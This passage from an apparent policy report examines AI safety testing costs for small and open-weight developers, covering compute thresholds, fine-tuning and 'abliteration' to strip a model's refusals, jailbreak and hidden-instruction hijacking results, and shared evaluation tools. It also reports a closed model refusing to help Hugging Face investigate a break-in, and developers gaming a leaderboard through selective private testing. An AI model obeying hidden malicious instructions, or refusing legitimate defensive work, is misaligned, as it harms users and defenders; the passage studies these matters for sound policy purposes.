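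Public buyers can undo the exemptions most directly, because they can write a requirement into a tender. If a ministry demanded the EU Code's full set of assessments for every AI purchase, exempt developers would have to complete them to win its business. The ministry could avoid this by accepting less extensive evidence for models well below the frontier, since a model that sorts planning applications does not need the same testing as one that can find unknown flaws in software.

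### Dangerous models below the lines

Another objection to the exemptions is that they protect small companies by leaving some dangerous models untested. A model that helps someone design a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer has only $300 million in revenue. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

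Compute thresholds made more sense when larger training runs reliably produced more capable models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track the chips and electricity such runs needed and roughly predict what a run would produce. Better training methods now let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Maldonado adds that distilled models inherit much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of its cost, and that newer reasoning models do much of their computing while answering questions, computing that the thresholds don't count. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) records the complaint that the fixed threshold in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, could catch ordinary work and still miss a smaller model with worrying abilities.

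The White House's exemption for open models is the hardest to defend on safety grounds. クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) calls it a strange place to draw the line. A developer can withdraw a closed model if testers find a problem after release, but it can't take back published weights, so testing before release matters more for an open model. The best argument for the exemption is that open models were less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported in August that they did not yet match the top American models. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close in July, so that argument probably won't hold for long.

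Maldonado would replace fixed numbers with a definition based on dangerous abilities, which the government's testing office, CAISI, would write in consultation with industry and update regularly. The rules would then cover efficient models that are dangerous and exempt large models that are harmless. But incumbents would have another document to influence, and a small developer would have to test its model to learn whether the rules require testing.

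LawAI's approach avoids some of this by using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a complement. The compute threshold could be well below 10^26 operations if models above it first took a screening test that cost about as little as the automated benchmarks described earlier, and only those that scored high went on to expert red teams. A regulator would need to set a minimum level of elicitation for the screening test, and someone would have to build the test and keep it up to date.

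## Why tests built for hosted models fit open-weight developers badly

A cheap screening test works on any model, but the right response to a high score depends on whether the developer keeps control of the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models on their own computers and send customers only the answers, while an open-weight developer gives users the model itself.

A company that hosts its model can filter dangerous requests and answers, watch for suspicious users and ban them, tighten the filters after an incident, and withdraw the model as a last resort. None of these system-level safeguards is included when a developer releases the weights. Model-level safeguards are included, because training a model to refuse certain requests changes the weights themselves. But anyone who has the weights can undo these safeguards by training the model further or by editing the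 weights to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration.

Hardware only slightly limits who can do this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary desktop computer has, but an attacker can rent a large enough machine by the hour.

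### How the assessment changes

| Step | Hosted model | Published weights | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios | Misuse that gets past filters and account checks | Misuse with no filters, plus whatever others may train the model to do | Somewhat higher |
| Test tasks | Biology, chemistry and cyber tasks | The same tasks | None |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools and a version without refusals | Also further training in dangerous skills | Much higher |
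| Verdict | Ability and safeguards together | Ability almost alone | Little, but the bar is harder to clear |
| Outside tests | Only with the developer's permission | Open to anyone with the hardware, after publication | Lower |
| After release | Monitoring, new filters, withdrawal | Watching public reports of misuse | Lower, but the developer can repair little |

Elicitation, or drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, accounts for most of the new cost. A host can reasonably limit its tests to the model it plans to sell and a version without refusals, in case an attacker gets past the filters. An open-weight developer also has to ask what a stranger with money and expertise could train the model to do. If someone finds a better elicitation method next year, a host can test again and add a filter, but published weights stay as they are. The open-weight developer therefore needs a wider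 safety margin at release, though nobody knows how wide it should be.

Open weights make outside testing easier. CAISI, the US government's testing office, downloaded Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It did not need Z.ai's permission. Z.ai had published no results of its own on the model's hacking ability or safeguards, but the public still got an assessment, at no cost to the company. A small open-weight developer could save money in the same way if someone were interested enough to test its model, but the results would arrive after the weights had been released.

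Some developers create a short window before releasing the weights by hosting the model first. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners helped with the tests, and Z.ai then published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access more permanently by requiring organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking.

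A window like this lets a developer sell access while outsiders look for alarming results, so the delay costs less than a full stop. But two weeks would probably be too short for trials with panels of biologists. Testers also depend on the developer's service until the weights are released, as they do with a closed model.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

The best-documented assessment of published weights comes from an incumbent, OpenAI, which released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach the "High" level of ability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

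Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. Playing that attacker, they made a version that almost never refused but kept its general abilities. They then trained versions for biology, with web access, and for cybersecurity. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below High, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

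The extra training raised the model's biology scores substantially, though it still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the others. Its average on four outside tests from SecureBio was about the same as o3's. The training made little difference in cybersecurity, where the model still scored below o3 and neither could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

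OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability threshold. Another open model already matched or nearly matched its scores on most of the biology tests, so the company judged the added risk to be small and published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. They also acknowledge that they gave the rival open models no extra training of this kind, which probably made gpt-oss look more advanced than it was. If anything, this would lead them to overstate the added risk.

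Even with better data, the comparison with existing models could let every release pass while open models as a group become very dangerous, because each model might be only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. The comparison is convenient for most small developers because they can point to a more capable open model, but the developer of the leading open model has to justify its release without that comparison.

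OpenAI hoped that other developers would use the method as guidance, but few could copy it in full because it relied on the company's own training software, private biology data and a version of o3 without refusals, which no competitor has. The EU's Code requires elicitation to match the attackers in the developer's scenarios, so the cost of testing depends largely on which attackers those scenarios include. Matching an attacker with $1 million to spend on computing would add $1 million to the hypothetical $4 million testing bill used earlier.

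There may be a cheaper version. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using web browsing, and found that the cyber training added little. A regulator could accept those two simpler steps from developers whose models are well behind the best open-weight models, and ask for the expensive training only from developers close to that level. This would need checking on newer models, since gpt-oss is more than a year old and extra training may now bring out abilities that it could not in 2025.

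The number of attempts also matters more when attackers have their own copy of the model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. A host might notice someone trying the same attack hundreds of times, but an attacker with a private copy can repeatedly search downloaded software for flaws unseen. Repeated attacks on a live system could still alert its owner.

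One safeguard that does survive publication is removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. OpenAI cut some of its biology data by about half, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a comparable model trained without the cut. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which Wallace and colleagues cite, was more hopeful that filtering could build in protection that resists tampering. Either way, the filtering has to happen before training, so it is too late for a startup adapting somebody else's model.

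### CAISI's comparisons

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks as agents built on the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

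In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accuses NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded weights, which does not. Hartford objects that NIST's report counted downloads of the weights while warning of national security risks. That is a fair objection to a warning about data, but a model that obeys malicious instructions is a problem wherever it runs.

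The jailbreak scores are also easy to misread. An attacker with the weights can remove the refusals, so the gap between 94% and 8% is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do. It matters much more to a business that wants to offer the model to customers.

The 2026 report on GLM-5.2 shows the mismatch most clearly. CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to compare raw ability and switched them back on to compare safeguards, but it added none to the Chinese models. This matches how people would encounter each model, since a user who hosts GLM-5.2 gets no filters unless they add some. But the comparison partly measures the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights, and a reader could mistake that for a difference in how carefully the companies trained their models. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved writing attacks on software,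 but a cloud company offering it behind its own filters might get a very different result.

In another respect, the test was too lenient on open models. CAISI did not test any model with its refusals removed, so it calls its misuse results a lower bound. OpenAI did test such versions of gpt-oss, so the two assessments are not comparable, even though both cover models with published weights.

CAISI has reasons to favour American companies, but not all of its findings have done so. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar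 performance. The following spring, CAISI (2026) compared China's DeepSeek V4 Pro with only the most cost-competitive American model, a choice that did not favour DeepSeek. It still found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

The same evaluation put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied about two. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on, which makes its figure more credible. But DeepSeek cannot check the results of a private test, and neither could a startup that got a bad score on one.

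A comparison between two open models avoids many of these problems. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it included gpt-oss for comparison. Kimi scored 50.5 to gpt-oss's 42.2 on one cyber benchmark, and 40.0 to 49.5 on the other. On these two tests, the Chinese model was not clearly more dangerous than the American one.

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models overall but was much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, on a network with no defenders. UK AISI and CAISI published the assessment before the planned release of the weights, but Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few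 tests, and a single benchmark determined the model's overall cyber score.

### Open weights under the EU's Code

The AI Act does not lighten safety duties for open-weight models with systemic risk. According to its recitals, developers may find it harder to comply once the weights are public, which is one reason the EU wants early notice of such models. Under the Code of Practice, safeguards must withstand attempts to train them away, and developers must take their release strategy into account. Filters on a company's own website would therefore do little to meet this requirement if the company also published the weights.

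The Code makes some allowances for open-weight developers. Developers must normally protect a model's weights from theft, but that duty ends when they publish the weights, and it never applies to a model less capable than one the public can already download. The Code's examples of monitoring include watching software repositories and public forums, which an open-weight developer can do. Other parts fit badly, such as the expectation that a developer will restrict or withdraw a model if its risk turns out to be unacceptable. Developers cannot withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded.

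Mistral, which signed the Code, therefore faces a harder test for an open systemic-risk model than for a hosted one with the same abilities. The Code does not require OpenAI's worst-case method, so Mistral could propose a cheaper one, but it would have to persuade the AI Office with few other published examples to cite.

The American state laws could treat similar companies very differently because their full duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was only $105 million, although CAISI put its stock-market value at $65 billion in July 2026. The White House's voluntary framework leaves out open models entirely.

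### Warnings from companies with something to sell

Free models threaten the income of companies that charge for access, and those companies have been among the loudest to warn about them. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models take away their commercial advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made a similar charge against Anthropic in July. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), the immediate dispute was over whether to label Chinese models as products of intellectual property theft. Sacks named Thinking Machines Lab and the coding startup Cursor as companies that had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A rule that kept such models off the market could also hurt American entrants.

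Publishing a model can't be undone, whatever the commercial interests of the people who point this out. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) explains that once people have downloaded a dangerous model, it is almost impossible to trace or destroy every copy.

The July dispute, however, followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own closed models. OpenAI did not notice the break-in for several days. Hugging Face asked a closed model to help investigate, but the model refused, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. A test that counts every refusal of a cyber question as a success doesn't measure how such refusals hinder defenders.

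The incumbents have not taken a single position either. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter that July against banning open weights, and OpenAI and Google added their names later. By August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was warning about open models with hacking skills near the frontier. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban. He wanted the government to test all models above a certain ability before release, and wrote that whether open models were riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

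The effect of this seemingly neutral rule depends on what counts as passing. If testers judge a model together with its safeguards, a company that hosts a dangerous model can add filters and release it, while an open-weight developer with an identical model has to keep the weights private. If they judge the bare model, neither can release it, and the incumbents lose a product. Testing models with their safeguards makes sense because filters lower the risk. It would also shield the incumbents from cheaper competitors, even if they had proposed it in good faith.

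Some early evidence bears on whether the warnings were exaggerated. In the autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability that caused alarm when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. He also argued that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. A series of critical software flaws then came to light in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it.

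Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, so a count of newly found flaws is a poor measure of harm, particularly as defenders find many of them first. None of this evidence concerns biology, where a patch can't fix the damage.

### A rival group with its own large backers

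On July 27 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open tools for cyber defence. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Cisco, IBM, Red Hat, Salesforce, Databricks, Hugging Face and Thinking Machines Lab among the founders. A week later the alliance had more than 120 members, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

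The alliance's first proposed standard, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would let organisations confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving AI agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn affected parties and recommend changes. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation published the draft for public comment.

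This suits open models better than a scheme that relies on developers' own records. When a bank runs a downloaded model, the developer sees nothing, but the bank can report what went wrong. SAFE might also compete with SAFA, the three incumbents' planned body. SAFA intends to write its own incident rules and may at first leave out many open-weight developers. A small company could end up reporting the same incident to both.

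The alliance's leading members also have much to gain. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, Red Hat makes money from open-source software, and CrowdStrike and Cisco sell security products. If their practices became the norm for reporting incidents, a small developer could face the same problem it fears from OpenAI and Anthropic. Public drafts and comments make this easier to spot than private talks between three labs would, but a startup still needs staff to take part.

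SAFE also leaves the main gap open, because it covers incidents once a model is in use and has no test for deciding whether to publish the weights. Microsoft has given the alliance PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, but it doesn't specify how strong an attacker to assume or which results are unacceptable. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. Safe harbours normally protect companies that meet certain conditions, so somebody would still have to decide which tests to require.

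The next chance to influence those tests may be NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model's help improves what people can do. The US agency is taking comments until February 22, 2027. Open-weight developers could ask it to specify when removing a model's refusals is enough and when a developer must also try the costly training that OpenAI used.

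## How shared tests can lower costs for newcomers

A small developer that wanted to copy OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss would have to repeat work OpenAI has already done, which supporters of common standards consider wasteful. If developers shared their tests, a newcomer could start from work that others, possibly including its competitors, had already paid for.

### What sharing saves

Suppose that n developers each need a suite of tests that costs B to build. If they all build their own, they spend nB in total. If they build one suite together and split the bill equally, each pays B/n, plus a cost a for adapting the suite to its own models, computers and staff:

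cost per developer = B/n + a

In an invented example, ten developers that each built their own $2 million test suite would spend $20 million in total. If they instead split the cost of one suite equally and each spent $200,000 adapting it, they would spend $4 million in total, or $400,000 each. The startup in the earlier example had revenue of $20 million and a testing bill of $4 million. If $2 million of that bill went on building tests, sharing would cut the bill to $2.4 million, which is 12% of revenue instead of 20%. The startup would still have to pay for a secure facility, a core team and the work on each model.

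In Europe, few developers would share the cost. The chairs of the Code of Practice's safety chapter wrote that they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement included with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In the example, each developer would pay $600,000 if five took part and about $333,000 if 15 did. With 15, most of what each developer paid would go to adaptation.

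Splitting B by revenue would almost eliminate the startup's share. If three of the ten developers earned $20 billion each and the other seven $20 million each, a startup would contribute about $665 to the $2 million suite but still pay $200,000 to adapt it. Making tests easy to install and run would therefore help entrants more than bargaining over who pays to build them. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, call this quality "portability". They expect portable tests to reduce the pressure towards industry concentration from regulatory costs, though they argue this without measuring it.

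If an incumbent has already built a suite and regulators adopt it as the standard, the incumbent pays nothing more. An entrant that gets the suite free pays only *a*, which is $1.8 million less than if it built its own. Compared with a new suite that all ten developers paid for equally, the entrant saves $200,000 and the incumbent saves $400,000. The incumbent also gets a standard that fits its own models.

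The entrant gains only if the cost of adopting the suite, a, is less than it would otherwise have spent on tests acceptable to the regulator, which may be much less than B. An entrant with a clever way to produce such tests for $150,000 would lose $50,000 by adopting the incumbent's suite instead. One that already had good tests would lose the full $200,000. The incumbent could also charge for the suite or keep changing it. At $200,000 per change, nine changes would use up the $1.8 million saving, although the entrant would also have had to spend something on updating its own suite.

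### What developers can share today

| Shared resource | Who made it | Who can use it | What the user still pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and Inspect Evals | The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), with partners for the test collection | Anyone | Computing, secure machines, staff, and checks on the tests themselves |
| Petri and Bloom | Anthropic; the non-profit Meridian Labs now develops Petri | Anyone | The models that conduct and judge the tests |
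| AILuminate | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Anyone can practise on public prompts; MLCommons runs the official test | Separate tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Government testing | UK AISI, CAISI and similar institutes | Developers whose models the institutes choose to test | Staff time, and any tests the law requires beyond the government's |

UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running and scoring tests, in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Inspect's accompanying collection, Inspect Evals, now has more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates models, gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has also built its testing platform on Inspect.

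Besides this software, a developer testing a powerful model needs somewhere to run untrusted code safely and a way to control and record its use of other companies' models. The UK's AI Security Institute says that every team attempting serious evaluation has built much of this from scratch. In June 2026 the institute published a playbook describing how it built its own system, with code for some of the parts. A startup can copy the design, but it still has to rent the computers and find engineers who can run them.

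In Petri, an "auditor" AI model acts out scenarios with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bloom examines particular behaviours in more depth. Both tools mainly test how a model tends to behave, which is relevant to loss of control but doesn't establish whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

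In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it did this because people would trust the results more if no AI lab controlled the tool. The handover also means that Anthropic can't directly change Petri to suit its own models.

Running Petri still costs money. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* warns that the auditor model typically uses the most tokens, and that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing results. In the guide's example, one Claude model audits an OpenAI model and another judges the transcripts. Users can choose other models, but a newcomer that wants a strong auditor may have to buy access from an established competitor.

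An add-on called Dish makes the tests more realistic by running them inside the software that customers use. The software index PyPI lists Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI as examples. A startup with its own coding agent may have to write software to connect it, which would be part of the adaptation cost a.

AILuminate tests whether chat models give harmful answers in a dozen categories, and MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. A low rate of harmful answers is useful to show customers, but it reveals little about what a model could do if someone removed its refusals.

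Government institutes can test for things that no public test collection covers, but a startup can't count on their help. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all centred their work on evaluations and had no regulatory powers. At the time, the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff. An institute with limited staff will usually test the most capable models first, and those mostly belong to incumbents. CAISI's reports on Chinese open-weight models are a partial exception, since it tested several without needing their developers' help.

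### Keeping shared tests in working order

Free test collections need maintenance, and in 2025 the maintainers of Inspect Evals struggled to pay for it. Arcadia Impact, which manages the collection, asked for $50,000 on the grant site Manifund. A contract with UK AISI provided £53,000 for three months, enough for 1.2 full-time-equivalent staff, but the maintainers had asked for three staff. The extra $50,000 would have brought the three-month budget to about £90,000, or £360,000 a year. That annual figure is roughly the highest salary The Future Society found in Anthropic's advertisements for a single red teamer.

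Donors supplied the $50,000. Two of them, the researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. UK AISI has continued to maintain the collection and released *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on November 23. But a small developer that relies on a free suite needs to know that someone will still maintain it next year.

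Poor maintenance also shifts costs back to users. Staff at UK AISI and CAISI told the maintainers that they didn't fully trust the tests, so they had to run their own quality checks. Some tests crashed, and others failed without warning, for example because a tool was badly set up. A model that can't use its tools looks less dangerous than it is. If every developer has to repeat the same checks, sharing tests saves them less.

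The maintainers' own checks have limits too. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, explain that volunteers compare each test's results with the original researchers' and look into differences of more than 5%. Such differences are common because researchers often don't publish their exact settings. To save money, the volunteers often run only 10–20% of a test or spend at most $100, which Abbas and colleagues acknowledge can miss rare but important cases.

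Shared methods can save money as well. To decide how often to repeat a test, Abbas and colleagues use a formula from Evan Miller of Anthropic. They run 100 questions ten times each. They then calculate how much the score on a single question varies between runs, E[σ²], and how much the average scores vary between questions, Var(x̄). K repeats are enough when

E[σ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

Beyond that point, more runs cost money and add little precision. A startup can use the formula for free, even though an incumbent's employee developed it. But the formula is designed for average scores, so it would be a poor guide where one successful attack in hundreds of attempts matters.

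### Reusing an earlier assessment

The Code of Practice lets a developer reuse some results and skip part of the work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or its developer must have completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office. The new model's developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

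The developer compares the two models separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must not score higher on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-relevant abilities, except for small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially riskier.

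The developer of a qualifying model can skip outside evaluation before release, and doesn't have to give outside testers free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the usual six-monthly update. The developer still has to run its own tests on the model and justify to the AI Office its comparison with the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

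This provision favours companies with earlier models of their own. Under the Code, a developer counts as knowing enough about any model it built. It counts as knowing enough about another company's model only if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters, which an entrant cannot access if the model is closed. An entrant without all this could still try to show that it knew enough, but it would have to allow a wider safety margin.

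An open-weight model could serve as the reference if its developer had published enough about it. A startup trying to compete at the frontier in 2026 would need a recent open-weight model whose developer had completed the full process. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 with a long technical report, is one candidate, but the startup would expect to beat its scores easily and would then no longer qualify.

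As a rough illustration, suppose that outside tests make up half of the $1 million cost of assessing each model in the earlier example. A large lab that releases a flagship and five less capable models, and uses the flagship as the reference for the others, saves $2.5 million. A startup that releases its first model saves nothing, and the $500,000 it pays for outside tests is 2.5% of its revenue. The large lab would barely notice its saving, so the main effect is that the startup misses out on relief it needs more.

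This advantage is limited. An incumbent must still do the full assessment if its new flagship is materially more capable than its last one, and an entrant's second model can qualify on the same terms as an incumbent's. The rule is also reasonable, because a company can't reliably vouch for a model it knows little about. The AI Office could narrow the gap by publishing a list of reference models with their benchmark scores, if the models' developers agreed to share enough information about them.

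### What happened on a shared leaderboard

Large developers can gain more than small ones from a shared test, even when the test is open to everyone. The best-measured example is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chat models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for its opponents' strength.

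In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, which involved 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and the startup Reka tested one. They found no private tests by academic labs. The paper's conference version adds that the model Meta released after its 27 tests took second place.

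Large developers also received more of the visitors' prompts and votes, which they could use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in as many as 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for any Reka model. A developer that serves its own model to the site sees every prompt the model receives, while a developer whose model runs on a third party's computers could request only 20% of the data from its contests.

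To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a related test, when trained without Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. The extra data did little for its performance on other tasks, so most of the improvement was specific to this kind of test.

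Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open-weight models seemed to appear less often than closed ones. The study is therefore also a smaller developer's account of using a shared test, and its main complaint is about fairness, not cost.

Arena, the site's operator, disputed much of this. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. In early 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. It also objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't prove that training on the data would raise a model's score with human voters.

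Arena put the open models' share of contests at 40.9%, in reply to a figure of 8.8% that left out open-weight models such as Llama. Singh and colleagues' estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

The two sides disagree far more about how much a developer gains by testing many versions and picking the best. Singh and colleagues' summary of their simulation gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, but their detailed discussion gives about 50 points for 20. Arena estimates 11 points for 50 versions after 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in. The gain depends mostly on how much the versions differ. If their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5s and the best of 50 by about 2.2s. A gain of 100 points from ten versions therefore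 implies an s of about 65, while Arena's estimate implies about 5.

In an experiment, Singh and colleagues entered the same model in Arena twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models in between. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap could be due to chance, which more votes would correct. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. More votes would not remove a real difference between versions, and a developer that can try 27 versions has a better chance of finding one that voters like.

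A shared dangerous-capability test would reverse the incentive, because a developer usually wants a low score. A lab with unlimited private attempts could enter many versions and release the one that looked safest, or train its model to refuse questions like those in the test. A startup with one attempt would not have these options. Singh and colleagues' main recommendations were that Arena publish every score and limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions at a time, such as three, and both would work here too. Arena chose the milder step of marking a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

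### What a shared suite can't supply

The most useful tests for biological weapons risk are also the hardest to share. A realistic test may contain information that would help an attacker, and publishing it would also let developers train on it. Testers therefore keep some questions private, but Abbas and colleagues note that there is no standard way to access private test sets. Each group has its own rules. A lab with an established biosecurity team will find it easier to satisfy these rules than a company unknown in the field.

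Inspect Evals had nine categories in 2025, including cybersecurity and safeguards, but none specifically for biological or chemical weapons. A startup could therefore get much of its cybersecurity testing free but still have to pay for biological testing.

Developers who use shared tests also still need the skill to bring out a model's full ability. Abbas and colleagues avoid special prompts and tools when they compare models, because nobody could try every technique on every model. This makes the comparison more consistent, but the scores may be too low for a dangerous capability assessment, which has to allow for a skilled attacker. Under the Code, testers should have both technical skill and knowledge of the subject, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience. It also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, so a small developer can need a month of expert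 work to use a downloaded test properly.

Outside evaluators are scarce as well. The Code makes an exception for developers that can't find a qualified one, but a startup that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The startup also has weaker evidence than an incumbent that booked the evaluators first. Small signatories can't count on help from the AI Office, which under the Code only "may provide support or resources".

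Sharing tests also carries a safety risk. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection could create an "evaluation monoculture", in which everyone misses the same abilities and copies the same errors. If two independent tests each had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, both would miss it only 4% of the time. Two developers running the same flawed test wouldn't get that protection. Regulators could require every developer to run a common suite and let them add their own tests, though the extra tests would use up some of the savings from sharing.

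The published endorsements of these tools are good evidence that evaluators save time, but not much evidence about startups that train models. Those in the UK AISI announcement come from evaluators and from Inspect's creator, and those in the Manifund request come from UK AISI staff and volunteer contributors. A newcomer starts with less expertise, so adapting the tools could take it much more work than it took Apollo.

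### Proposals for publicly run tests

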